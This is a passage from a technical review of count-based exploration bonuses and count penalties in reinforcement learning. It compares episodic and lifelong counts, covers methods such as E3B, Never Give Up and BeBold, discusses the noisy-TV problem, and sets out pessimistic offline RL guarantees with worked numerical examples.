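The improvement in RiverSwim is clear, and brings a simple model-free agent close to the planning algorithms. The SixArms intervals overlap too much to support a conclusion. Besides including rewards, the new bonus counts state-action pairs, uses the ℓ2 norm and takes a logarithm. Tse and colleagues suggest that including rewards helps the agent learn faster, but the experiment doesn't test these changes separately.

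No deep version of this bonus seems to exist yet. *DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) trains a neural network to approximate the default representation's principal eigenvector, which gives each state a number that summarises how the states connect and where rewards are low. It uses the eigenvector to guide an agent towards a goal rather than to count visits.

### Norms as penalties

No published method appears to use the norm of the successor representation as a count penalty in offline learning. An obvious obstacle is that offline methods usually train on a fixed dataset until their estimates converge. In a continuing tabular task, the ℓ1 norm would then converge to the same value for a state with one record as for a state with a thousand, as long as the data also include what follows. The substochastic version would distinguish these states, but computing it requires the table of counts it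 is supposed to replace.

The norm also reflects the wrong future path for this purpose. In the chain that Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues describe, the norms of the first two states depend on what followed the recorded action a, so they don't indicate that action b at the third state is untried.

The closest method to a penalty rewards familiarity. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on expert demonstrations that contain no rewards. It learns successor features of state-action pairs from the demonstrations and uses their ℓ2 norm itself as the reward, so pairs the expert visited often should earn more. On a simulated tap-turning task, an offline agent trained with this reward scored 51.6, compared with 20.3 for direct imitation of the expert's actions. On simpler tasks, the two methods often scored close to each other.

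The norm was often too high for pairs outside the demonstrations, so a penalty that used it as a count would dangerously overcount them. When Azad and colleagues added noise to expert trajectories, a network trained in the ordinary way gave the noisy versions almost the same total reward as the originals. They corrected this by training the network on slightly altered copies of the recorded pairs, lowering the reward in proportion to each copy's distance from the original. The correction works mainly near the demonstrations, and pairs far from any recorded example can still receive high rewards.

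## Counts over one episode and counts over a lifetime

Agents usually train in episodes, separate attempts that each begin from a starting state. A lifelong count, N, covers all the episodes so far, while an episodic count, N_e, resets to zero at the start of each episode. If an agent passes through a doorway once in each of 1,000 episodes, the doorway's lifelong count is 1,000 and a bonus of 1/√N has fallen to about 0.03. Its episodic count is 1 every time, so a bonus of 1/√N_e is still 1.

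Only the lifelong count measures the agent's lack of knowledge about a state, because the accuracy of an average reward depends on the total number of samples, not on how many episodes they came from. The episodic count measures how much of the environment the agent has visited in the current episode. It resets when an episode begins, so the agent gets a full bonus for reaching a familiar doorway in its thousandth episode, although it has almost nothing left to learn there.

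### When every episode has a new layout

Adding up visits across episodes makes sense only if the environment stays the same. Many training environments generate a new map for each episode, and a full description of the state then includes the map, so no state from one episode occurs in another. A state's lifelong count therefore includes only visits from the current episode. This count stays near 1 for almost every state, so it does not distinguish less familiar states from more familiar ones. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) predicts that count-based exploration will be less effective in such environments.

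Counting something coarser, such as the agent's position, allows repeats but causes overcounting. After 1,000 episodes, the top-left corner has a high count, even though that corner of the latest map may contain something new.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) measured the effect in MultiRoom, a task from the dungeon-game suite MiniHack. The agent must cross six rooms to reach a goal, which gives the only reward. Touching the lava walls ends the episode. Both bonuses were based on visits to positions. The lifelong bonus was 1/√N, where N is the number of visits across all episodes, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 after that. The table shows average rewards over five runs.

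| Number of maps | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifelong bonus was useless with only ten maps. Once the agent has used up the bonus at a position, it has little reason to return, even if the next map's goal is there.

### The corridors example

An episodic bonus can fail even when the map never changes. Suppose M corridors lead away from the start, only one has a reward at its end, and an episode lasts just long enough to walk down one of them. The agent earns the same episodic bonus in every corridor, every episode, so it has no reason to try a different one. Henaff and colleagues put its chance of success at 1/M, or 10 per cent with ten corridors. A lifelong bonus runs out in the corridor the agent keeps using, so the agent tries the others.

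The 1/M figure applies when the agent settles on one corridor. If it chose at random in every episode, it would find the reward after M episodes on average. In a MiniHack task with a single map of corridors and dead ends, agents earned an average reward of 0.96 with the lifelong bonus and 0.10 with the episodic bonus. The episodic result varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

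*Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (Parisi, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the episodic bonus discourages exploration. An agent can start by going either to a pair of states that it can alternate between or to a dead end where it must stay. Alternating between two states gives more episodic bonus than staying in one, so an agent that maximises this bonus never visits the dead end. As a compromise, the paper's method resets the counts at random, with a probability of at most 1 − γ per step. With γ = 0.99, resets happen at most once every 100 steps on average, so the counts often carry over from one episode to the next.

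### What the episodes have in common

Which bonus works better depends on what is counted as well as on the number of maps. In KeyRoom, another MiniHack task, the agent must find a key and open a door, and the positions of both change in every episode. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages there instead of positions, the lifelong bonus earned 0.97 and the episodic one 0.89. In MultiRoom with a new map every episode, switching from positions to messages raised the lifelong bonus's result from 0.00 to 0.99 and lowered the episodic bonus's from 0.87 to 0.59. Unlike a position, the message that a door has opened signals progress on any map.

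One way to judge whether a lifelong bonus will help is to compare V_c(z), the lowest optimal value of any state on map c that has the feature z, across maps. If V_c is similar on all maps, a lifelong bonus eventually leads the agent to features that are valuable everywhere. If it varies, the bonus for a feature may run out before the agent reaches the map where that feature matters. Similarity was measured as the average cosine similarity between the functions for two randomly drawn maps, which is 1 if they have the same shape. It was 0.198 for positions in MultiRoom, 0.951 for messages in MultiRoom and 0.991 for messages in KeyRoom.

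The researchers also report that the lifelong bonus performs worse as the number of maps grows, and that the similarity for positions falls too, from 1 for one map to 0.465 for three and 0.278 for ten. This adds little support, because the fall in similarity reflects only the number of maps. The figures are what one would get if any two different maps had a similarity of 0.198 and the random draw sometimes picked the same map twice. For three maps, 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.198 = 0.465.

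### Multiplying the two bonuses

A designer who does not know how much the episodes share can multiply the episodic and lifetime bonuses, so that a state's bonus is 1/√N on its first visit in an episode and zero afterwards. In Henaff and colleagues' tests, agents trained with this combined bonus scored 0.83 in MultiRoom with positions and endless new maps, 0.91 in the corridors task, and at least 0.97 in both tasks with messages.

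These tests used features that the researchers chose by hand. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, had shown how much depends on that choice. Three earlier methods for changing environments, including RIDE, failed on simple grid mazes without their episodic counts. But one of them, NovelD, also failed with its episodic count in MiniHack, because each observation there includes a clock and is therefore unique. Their alternative, E3B, uses a learned feature vector φ and the bonus

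b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ (Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI)⁻¹ φ(s)

where the sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. Apart from λ, this is the inverse count that a linear coin-flip network learns, restricted to one episode. If each state has its own feature, the bonus is 1/(n + λ) after n earlier visits. With λ = 0.1, a first visit earns 10 and a second earns 0.91.

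The 2023 study combined E3B with several lifelong bonuses on 16 MiniHack tasks. Adding a lifelong bonus brought no meaningful improvement, but multiplying E3B's bonus by the novelty signal from random network distillation (RND) clearly raised the median score. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the lifelong bonus soon becomes negligible in a sum because it shrinks during training while the episodic bonus resets every episode. In a product, it still affects which states receive larger bonuses.

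The same trade-off appeared with images. In Habitat, a simulator of realistic building interiors, E3B explored well and RND poorly. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the map never changes, RND did better than E3B. The product of the two bonuses nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge, but in Habitat it did better than RND and worse than E3B. These comparisons had three runs each.

### Never Give Up

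*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) also multiplies an episodic bonus by a lifelong factor, but limits what the factor can do. The agent stores a feature vector for every observation in the current episode. To estimate an episodic count, the program finds the k stored vectors nearest to the new one and adds up their similarities:

N̂_e(s) = Σ ε / (dᵢ²/d_m² + ε)

Here dᵢ is the distance to neighbour i, d_m² is a running average of squared neighbour distances and ε is a small constant. An exact repeat adds 1 and a distant neighbour adds almost nothing. Four exact repeats among otherwise distant neighbours therefore give a count of about 4 and an episodic bonus of about 0.5. The full bonus is approximately

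(1/√N̂_e(s)) × min(max(α(s), 1), 5)

where α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the state's RND error exceeds its running average. The factor can multiply the episodic bonus by up to 5 for a state that is new to the agent, but it can never reduce it. The doorway in the first example would still earn a bonus of about 1 in its thousandth episode, compared with 0.03 under the simple product.

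This keeps the agent returning to familiar places that may lead to new ones. The bonus never disappears, so the agent learns several policies that weight the bonus differently, including one that ignores it. Badia and colleagues report an average score of 8,400 on Pitfall!, a game on which every bonus in Taïga and colleagues' comparison produced an average score below zero. But in MiniHack, Henaff and colleagues found the nearest-neighbour count considerably worse than E3B's bonus. They suspect that a single feature with large values can dominate the distances.

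### BeBold

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, reward the agent for crossing from familiar states into unfamiliar ones. A move from s to s′ earns

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

if it is the agent's first visit to s′ in the episode, and nothing otherwise. Moving from a state with 100 lifelong visits to one with 2 earns 0.49, while moving from one with 100 to one with 90 earns 0.001. Without the first-visit rule, the agent could step back and forth across the boundary and collect the bonus each time, since the max removes any penalty for going back.

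Using the difference also removes a bias towards long corridors. A plain count bonus rewards every new state, so a longer corridor gives more total reward. Where counts fall steadily along a path, BeBold's differences add up to 1/N at the end minus 1/N at the start, whatever the path's length. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four corridors of lengths 40, 10, 30 and 10. An agent with a plain count bonus visited them about 66,000, 8,000, 23,000 and 13,000 times on average, while one with the unclipped difference visited each between 25,000 and 29,000 times.

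In larger problems, BeBold replaces 1/N with the RND error, which it learns across all maps, and keeps the episodic counts in an ordinary table. It solved 12 difficult tasks in the MiniGrid suite of grid mazes, while RIDE, the best of the other methods, made progress on six. In an ablation, RND with the first-visit rule alone failed on two of four tasks, including one with 12 rooms.

However, Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, solved the same 12-room task using only an episodic bonus of β/√N_e. They counted the agent's true position in the maze, whereas BeBold counts its partial view. For that task, at least, a good episodic count makes the lifelong part unnecessary. But in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), adding an episodic count bonus to agents that learn a series of tasks did not help consistently.

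### The moving-target problem

All count bonuses shrink as the agent collects them, so the agent is learning to pursue a reward that keeps changing. After 100 visits to a state, the agent's average bonus there is 0.19, but the next bonus will be 0.10. An agent that estimates the bonus by averaging past ones therefore expects almost twice what it will get.

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, trace the problem to the agent's input. The reward depends on counts that the agent does not see, so the best action may depend on information its policy lacks. Parisi and colleagues think this does not matter in practice because the bonuses change slowly. That is plausible for lifelong counts late in training, since going from 10,000 visits to 10,001 lowers the bonus by only 0.005 per cent, but less so for episodic counts.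 An episodic first-visit bonus drops from 1 to 0 in one step, and the agent may be unable to tell from its current view whether it has been there before. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) similarly argues that the choice of episodic bonus and the design of the agent's memory are linked when the agent sees only part of its situation.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose adding the counts to the agent's input, so that the bonus is a fixed function of that input. In a maze, the policy receives the table of visit counts along with the usual observation. With E3B, it receives the matrix from the bonus formula, or just its diagonal. The drawback is that the input becomes much larger. Lifelong counts only rise, so the same table never occurs twice, and the method relies on the network to generalise between similar tables.

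In a maze where the goal was 75 coordinated actions away, three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only when their input included the counts. One of these had a recurrent network, which could in principle have learned to compute the counts from past observations. In a procedurally generated maze with image observations, E3B reached the goal consistently only when the counts were added to its input.

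The results were mixed against DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for earning reward. On the largest grid of DeepSea, a problem that gets harder as the grid grows, DQN scored 0.42 when given the counts, compared with 0.10 for DeRL. With PPO, another learning algorithm, DeRL led by 0.63 to 0.07 on the second-largest grid.

### Which count a cautious agent needs

A count penalty or a request for help should depend on whether the agent has enough data to trust its estimates, so it should use the lifelong count or, in offline learning, a count over the whole dataset. A penalty based on the episodic count would be largest at the start of every episode, however well the agent knew the starting state. It would also shrink while the agent stood still. After 100 steps in one unfamiliar place, 1/√N_e would be 0.1, even if the agent had stopped learning. A high episodic count can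 still be a useful warning, since an agent that has returned to the same junction 50 times in one episode is probably stuck.

The lifelong count fails as a safeguard, as it does as a bonus, when each episode brings a new layout. Suppose a cleaning robot has trained in 1,000 houses and stood once in each at a spot two metres inside the front door. If its program counts positions, the penalty for that spot in a new house is only 0.03β, even if a staircase leads down from it. If the program counts full camera images, every view in the new house is unfamiliar and the robot asks for help at every step.

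Training in more houses would give the robot a more precise estimate of the average danger two metres inside a front door, but not of the danger in this house. The designer needs features that mean the same thing in every house, such as a drop in the floor ahead. The similarity measure of Henaff and colleagues can compare candidate features, but it requires the optimal values, which are rarely available outside simple simulated tasks. They tested it only on exploration bonuses, so using it to choose penalties is an extrapolation.

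## When random observations look new

A robot that counts whole camera images may find almost every view new, even in a house it knows well, because a television or leaves moving outside a window keep the images from repeating. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen full of static and never leaves it. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber was studying agents that earn rewards for errors in their own predictions.

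### Random moves and random pictures

A count of states and actions still works when an action has random results. In RiverSwim, a stroke against the current may succeed or fail, but every stroke adds one to the count for that state and action. With repeated strokes, the agent gradually learns the odds and its bonus shrinks, although the result of the next stroke remains just as unpredictable.

Random content in an observation can keep its count from rising. Suppose an agent presses a button on a TV remote 10,000 times. Each press earns a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the resulting picture has appeared so far.

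| What the television shows | Total bonus | Bonus for the last press |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 199 | 0.01 |
| 100 equally frequent channels | 1,859 | 0.1 |
| A new picture every time | 10,000 | 1 |

With 100 channels, the count bonus wears off slowly, but a bonus for prediction error would not wear off at all. If a list of 100 numbers represents the channel, with a 1 for the channel showing and 0 for the rest, the best prediction is 0.01 for each number, and the squared error is 0.99 on every press. The count bonus has this problem only when pictures rarely repeat. This can happen even with a finite number of pictures. With a million equally likely channels, only about 50 of the 10,000 presses would show a repeat.

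The difference matters for claims that counts are immune to noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite *RIDE* as evidence that agents using counts reliably escape noisy televisions in grid mazes. The noise in the *RIDE* maze was a ball that changed colour at random, like a television with a few channels. The Freeway agent that stood still to watch new arrangements of traffic was closer to the case in the third row of the table.

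The pseudo-count of static can grow even if no frame repeats. Suppose a density model treats the pixels as independent and has been trained only on black-and-white static, in frames of 42 by 42 pixels. By the usual formula, a new frame of static has a pseudo-count of about 5 after 10,000 frames and about 570 after a million. But the model gives every other black-and-white picture nearly the same count, including a warning message that has never appeared.

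### Noise and the cautious agent

When the count sets a penalty, noise can make a familiar place look new. Suppose the penalty is β/√n per step, where n is the visit count, and a delivery robot has crossed a lobby with a large video screen 10,000 times. The penalty there should be 0.01β per step, but every camera image was different, so each has a count of 1 and the penalty is β. Over a 20-step crossing, the total is 20β instead of 0.2β. The robot would then avoid the familiar lobby and choose a back corridor it has visited only 16 times, where the penalty is 0.25β per step, as long as that route took fewer than 80 steps.

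If the robot instead asks for help whenever the count is low, it will ask at every step in the lobby, no matter how many times it has crossed it. More data will not fix this, because every image of the lobby is new. Lowering the threshold or β would not help either, because an unfamiliar staircase also has a count of 1 on the first visit, so the robot would stop being cautious there too.

### Coarser codes

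The simplest remedy is to count visits using a code that leaves out the noise. Tang and colleagues' agent scored much higher on Montezuma's Revenge when their handmade code left out enemy positions. They knew which details to remove, but a general-purpose code has to leave out noise that nobody has identified in advance.

BASS averages brightness over square cells, and how well this filters out random noise depends on the number of brightness levels. In a cell of 20 by 20 pixels, black-and-white static has an average brightness close to half the maximum. With 20 levels, that lies on the boundary between two levels, so the cell's value switches between them at random. A screen of static covering 12 cells would produce about 4,000 common codes. With five levels, half brightness falls in the middle of a level, and the code almost never changes. But a white object on a black background must fill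 80 pixels of a cell, instead of 20, before the code changes.

Averaging also fails if the television shows photographs, because their average brightness varies. A code coarse enough to leave out the changing picture on the lobby screen may also leave out a spill on the floor, and a cautious robot would then treat the wet floor as familiar.

### Features the agent controls

Another approach is to learn features that describe only what the agent can affect. A network receives two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. Static on a distant screen doesn't help with that prediction, so training doesn't favor features that represent it.

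This stops working when the agent's own action causes the noise. If pressing a button changes the channel, a change of picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the network learns to represent the picture. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested this on a task in which an underpowered car must escape a valley, adding an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for prediction errors on controllable features visited 91 per cent of the state space without this action and 13 per cent with it.

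The problem also occurs in an unmodified game. In Bank Heist, a getaway car drives through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent with controllable features kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or how the dynamite would explode. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze.

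All these agents used prediction error, but counting the same features would not remove any noise they encode. Controllable features also suit exploration better than caution. A robot does not control an approaching forklift, so a penalty based on these features might stay low even if the robot had never encountered one.

### Subtracting the unpredictable part

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate how much of the prediction error is due to randomness and subtract it. Their network predicts the average value μ̂ of each pixel in the next frame and its variance σ̂². The agent's reward is the average over pixels of

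(s′ − μ̂)² − ησ̂²

where s′ is the pixel's actual value and η sets how much to subtract. For a pixel that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

The network learns the variance by minimising

(s′ − μ̂)² / σ̂² + λ log σ̂²

The first term pushes the variance up where errors are large, and the second keeps it from growing without limit. If the average squared error is E, the minimum is at σ̂² = E/λ. With λ = 1, the estimated variance equals the average squared error, whatever caused the error. If the network has not yet learned a predictable but difficult pattern, it may treat that error as randomness too, and the agent loses its reward for exploring there. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not cleanly separate error due to randomness from error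 due to incomplete learning, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

Their settings also subtracted more than was needed to cancel the noise. In the games Mario and Space Invaders, they used λ = 1 and η = 2, which subtracts about twice the expected error and so penalises the agent for watching static. In grid mazes, they used λ = 0.1 and η = 1, which subtracts about ten times the expected error, and replaced negative rewards with zero.

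With these settings, the method worked well against noise that the agent could trigger. In mazes of four and six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. This made an ordinary prediction-error agent explore far fewer states, while the corrected agent was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, where an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs, the corrected agent outscored random network distillation (RND) and controllable features. Without noise, both of those methods did better than the corrected agent. In Bank Heist, adding the correction to controllable features made the car cover more of the maze but lowered the score.

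The correction worked less well in Hou and colleagues' test with the car, where coverage fell from 33 to 13 per cent when they added noise. It also cannot fix a count directly, because a count has no prediction error to subtract the variance from.

### Rewarding progress instead of novelty

Hou and colleagues reward the agent for improvement in its predictions, a method they call learning-progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

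(expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

If the mean squared error for a transition falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the agent receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. If the error on static stays at 0.25, the reward is zero. The second network matters because an individual error depends partly on chance, so comparing single errors could give a negative reward even when the model had improved.

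Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. A small reward therefore guarantees a small information gain, but a larger reward need not mean a larger gain. The theorem thus does not establish their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain. The pseudo-count theorem of Bellemare and colleagues is one-sided in the same way. The theorem of Hou and colleagues also assumes normally distributed errors, and the photographs used as noise in their experiments need not satisfy this assumption.

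In the car test, adding noise reduced the coverage of learning progress from 77 to 67 per cent and that of an ensemble of models from 91 to 61 per cent. Learning progress's lead over the ensemble under noise is uncertain because there were five runs and their results varied widely. Without noise, four of the six other methods covered more than learning progress did.

The researchers also used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. Learning progress reached the most places in both noisy versions, with 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle produced a random photograph. They also claim it did best without noise, but their figures imply it reached about 1,269 places, slightly fewer than the 1,276 for an episodic novelty method. None of these comparisons included a lifelong count.

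Learning progress would be a poor measure of how cautious an agent should be. It is near zero both in states the agent has mastered and in states it cannot learn to predict. In offline learning, it would fall to zero everywhere once training on the fixed dataset had converged, even in states that appear only once.

Sometimes an agent does better with no bonus. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) tested agents that could turn on a screen of static anywhere in a maze. An agent without a bonus averaged about 0.85 out of a possible 1, and RND did worse. Adding a memory of past prediction errors to RND, so that only unfamiliar kinds of error earned a bonus, raised its average to 0.9. Even then, static earned larger bonuses than the sight of the goal.

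### The noisy ball that improved a count agent

Noise does not always make a count-based agent explore worse. Parisi and colleagues trained agents without a task in a maze of seven rooms, then measured how often the resulting policies reached the goals in ten other environments. In one version of the maze, the first room contained the colour-changing ball, which took a random colour whenever the agent used its "drop" action.

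| Method | Success without the noisy ball | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Count, random resets | 9.7% | 17.9% |
| Count, no resets | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| C-BET, random resets | 11.4% | 9.8% |

Parisi and colleagues' own method, C-BET, counts changes to the environment as well as states. Its success fell slightly, while the success of the plain count agent with random resets almost doubled.

The ball attracted the count agent, whose use of "drop" rose from 6 to 22 per cent of all actions. But its use of "toggle", which opens and closes doors, fell from 29 to 7 per cent, and its forward moves rose from 33 to 42 per cent. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the agent had been toggling too much and that the noise happened to reduce this. The effect depends on what the agent was doing before, so it is no reason to add noise. Without resets, the agent used "drop" even more, for 32 per cent of its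 actions, and its success fell. The result shows that attraction to noise and poor exploration should be measured separately.

### The alarm that a count bonus ignores

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* shows that a count bonus can favour useless observations even when there are only four of them. The agent uses a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes, inspection or play. In inspection mode, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then stays blank. In play mode, the display stays active and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. In both modes, the agent can observe the alarm at every second step.

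An agent learns more by inspecting than by playing. When it inspects, it also observes the alarm, and it can use the known rule to simulate everything the display would have shown. Playing can't recover the answer that inspection would have given, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent. Any method of guessing from a finite record is wrong at least half the time in some possible case.

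The paper proves that over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises its expected count bonus skips inspection. An agent that inspects sees the label 0 on all but at most two steps. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the right button sees two other labels on the display, each with its own count. Over 10,000 steps, inspection earns a bonus of at most about 201, while playing this way earns about 337. The bonus for each label wears off, as it does with the television channels, but play still earns about 1.7 times as much over long periods.

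The proof applies to agents that maximise the bonus perfectly over a fixed period. A real agent in training might inspect by chance and remember the answer. The preference also disappears over an infinite period, because the two choices tie.

A coarser code would not solve this problem, because the machine gives the inspection answer using the same four labels as the display, and merging the labels would erase the answer too. A reward for information gain favours inspection over any finite period, but computing it requires a list of the possible worlds and a probability for each, which agents in large problems rarely have.

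The example shows that the number of times an observation has occurred doesn't measure how much the agent can learn from it. After inspection, the answer has appeared only once, so a count penalty would treat it as poorly supported, even though inspecting again would add no information. The display's labels may have appeared thousands of times without revealing anything about the alarm. A count is a better guide when the agent is estimating an unknown average, such as the chance that a stroke succeeds in RiverSwim, because more samples make the estimate more accurate.

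## Count penalties with guarantees in small offline problems

An offline agent estimates average rewards and transition probabilities from a fixed dataset, and visit counts are a good guide to how uncertain those estimates are. In problems small enough for a table, theorists have proved limits on how much an agent can lose if it subtracts a count penalty from its estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, presents the penalty as an exploration bonus with the sign reversed.

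### Why the luckiest action wins

Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 0, and the dataset holds one reward for each, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore overestimates its reward by 1.54 on average. With 100 records per action, the average overestimate would be 0.15. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the error in its estimate come from the same data.

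The problem is worst when some actions have far fewer records than others. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, while every other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If a dataset has 980 records of the best action and one record of each of 20 others, the chance that at least one of those 20 records shows a reward of 1 is 99.7 per cent. An agent that picks the action with the highest average recorded reward would then choose such an action and receive 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size from 500 upwards there is a problem in which about nine in ten records are of the best action, yet picking the action with the highest recorded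 average gives almost 0.3 less reward than the best action.

An exploring agent would try the lucky action again and discover that it had overestimated the action's value, but an offline agent cannot. In problems with many steps, the maximum in the Bellman equation selects overestimates at every state and carries them back to earlier states.

### Two actions and a wrong count

The remedy is to choose the action with the highest lower confidence bound. For two actions with rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/(2N)), where the 2 inside the logarithm is the number of actions. With probability at least 95 per cent, both true means lie above their lower bounds.

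| Action | Average reward | Count used | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Second | 1.00 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Second, with a mistaken pseudo-count | 1.00 | 375 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

With true counts, the agent takes the first action. The second action succeeded both times it was tried, but an action that gives a reward of 1 only 30 per cent of the time would still succeed twice in a row 9 per cent of the time. If the agent instead uses a pseudo-count of 375 for the second action, the figure that a density model gave to a pump running against a shut valve, it takes that action even though it is almost untested. A much smaller error would have the same effect, since the agent chooses the second action as soon as its count reaches 10.

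### Value iteration with a lower confidence bound

Rashidinejad and colleagues extend this rule to problems with many steps in an algorithm called VI-LCB. It starts with every value at zero and repeats two updates:

Q(s, a) ← R̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) ← max Q(s, a)

As in MBIE-EB, R̂ is the average recorded reward and T̂ the recorded frequency of each next state. The penalty is

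b(s, a) = (1/(1 − γ)) √(L / max(N(s, a), 1))

where L is a constant that grows slowly with the size of the problem. Penalties pass back from later steps as bonuses do in MBIE-EB, so an action with thousands of records still gets a low value if it leads only to poorly recorded states.

For a state-action pair that never occurs in the data, the algorithm sets the average reward to zero, picks arbitrary transition probabilities and computes the penalty as if there had been one visit. L is greater than 1, so this penalty exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, and the pair's Q-value is negative. The algorithm changes a state's value and action only if the new value is higher. Values start at zero, so an unseen action can never replace the current one. Until some action has a Q-value above zero, the agent keeps its initial choice, the most frequent action in the data for that state.

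The version with a proof is far too cautious to use. It divides the dataset into parts and uses a fresh part for each round of updates to keep the errors independent. Rashidinejad and colleagues say this splitting is unnecessary in practice. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a million records, their formula makes L about 51,000 and splits the data into about 139 parts of 7,200 records. A state-action pair needs more than 51,000 records in a single part for its estimate to rise above zero, so every estimate stays at zero. The algorithm would return the most frequently recorded action in every state, whatever the rewards. A practitioner has to choose a much smaller constant, as with the exploration bonus in MBIE-EB.

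Jin and colleagues analyse a similar algorithm for episodes with a fixed number of steps, H. It works back from the last step and keeps each value between zero and the number of steps left. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features φ, its penalty is

β √(φᵀ (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ φ)

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs at that step. This is β times the square root of the E3B bonus, computed over the whole dataset instead of one episode. If each pair has its own feature and λ = 1, the penalty is β/√(N + 1).

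### The pessimism guarantee

Jin and colleagues' main theorem requires the penalty to be at least as large as the estimation error. Let V̂ be the agent's estimated values, B(s, a) the true average of the next reward plus V̂ at the next state, and B̂(s, a) the estimate of B from the data. The theorem assumes that |B̂ − B| is at most the penalty Γ for every pair at every step. The agent's Q-value is Q̂ = B̂ − Γ, so

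B − 2Γ ≤ Q̂ ≤ B

The right-hand inequality means that the agent never overestimates the value of its own policy. Its estimate is at most the true average reward at the last step, and by backward induction it is at most the true value at every earlier step.

The left-hand inequality limits how far the agent can underrate the best policy. In each state, V̂ is the highest Q̂, so it is at least the Q̂ of the action that the best policy would take. The gap between the best possible value and V̂ is therefore at most 2Γ for that action, plus the average gap at the next state. Adding up these gaps over an episode gives

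loss ≤ 2 Σ E*[Γ(s, a)]

where the sum runs over the H steps and E* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would meet. The agent's true value is at least V̂, so its loss cannot exceed this total.

The bound doesn't include penalties for pairs off the best policy's path, so the lucky actions that misled the greedy agent don't loosen it. If the best policy takes 10 steps, every pair on its path has 10,000 records and Γ = β/√N, the loss is at most 0.2β, however sparse the other data are. But the bound is useless if the data miss part of the best path. In the two-action example, it limits the loss to 0.09 if the first action is best, but only to 1.92 if the second is. Rewards there lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

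The same argument works for any other policy. If the data don't cover the best policy, the agent will still do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover closely.

### How wrong a pseudo-count can be

The theorem places a condition on the penalty, not on how the designer computes it, so it also covers penalties based on pseudo-counts. Suppose β/√N is large enough to cover the error at every pair, and a designer replaces it with β′/√N̂. The new penalty is at least as large as the old one exactly when

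N̂ ≤ (β′/β)² N

If no pseudo-count is more than κ times the true count, setting β′ = β√κ restores the guarantee. If the ratio has no upper limit, no choice of β′ works for every pair, because the error in an average of N samples shrinks only as fast as 1/√N. For example, a pseudo-count that grew like N² would give a penalty proportional to 1/N, which shrinks too fast for the same reason that Kolter and Ng ruled out such a bonus for PAC-MDP exploration.

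Undercounts weaken the guarantee but don't invalidate it, whereas an overcount anywhere can. Only undercounts on the best policy's path loosen the bound on the loss. If pseudo-counts on that path are at least 1/c of the true counts, the bound grows by a factor of at most √(κc). With overcounts of up to 4 times (κ = 4) and undercounts of up to 9 times (c = 9), the designer must double β, and the bound is up to six times as high.

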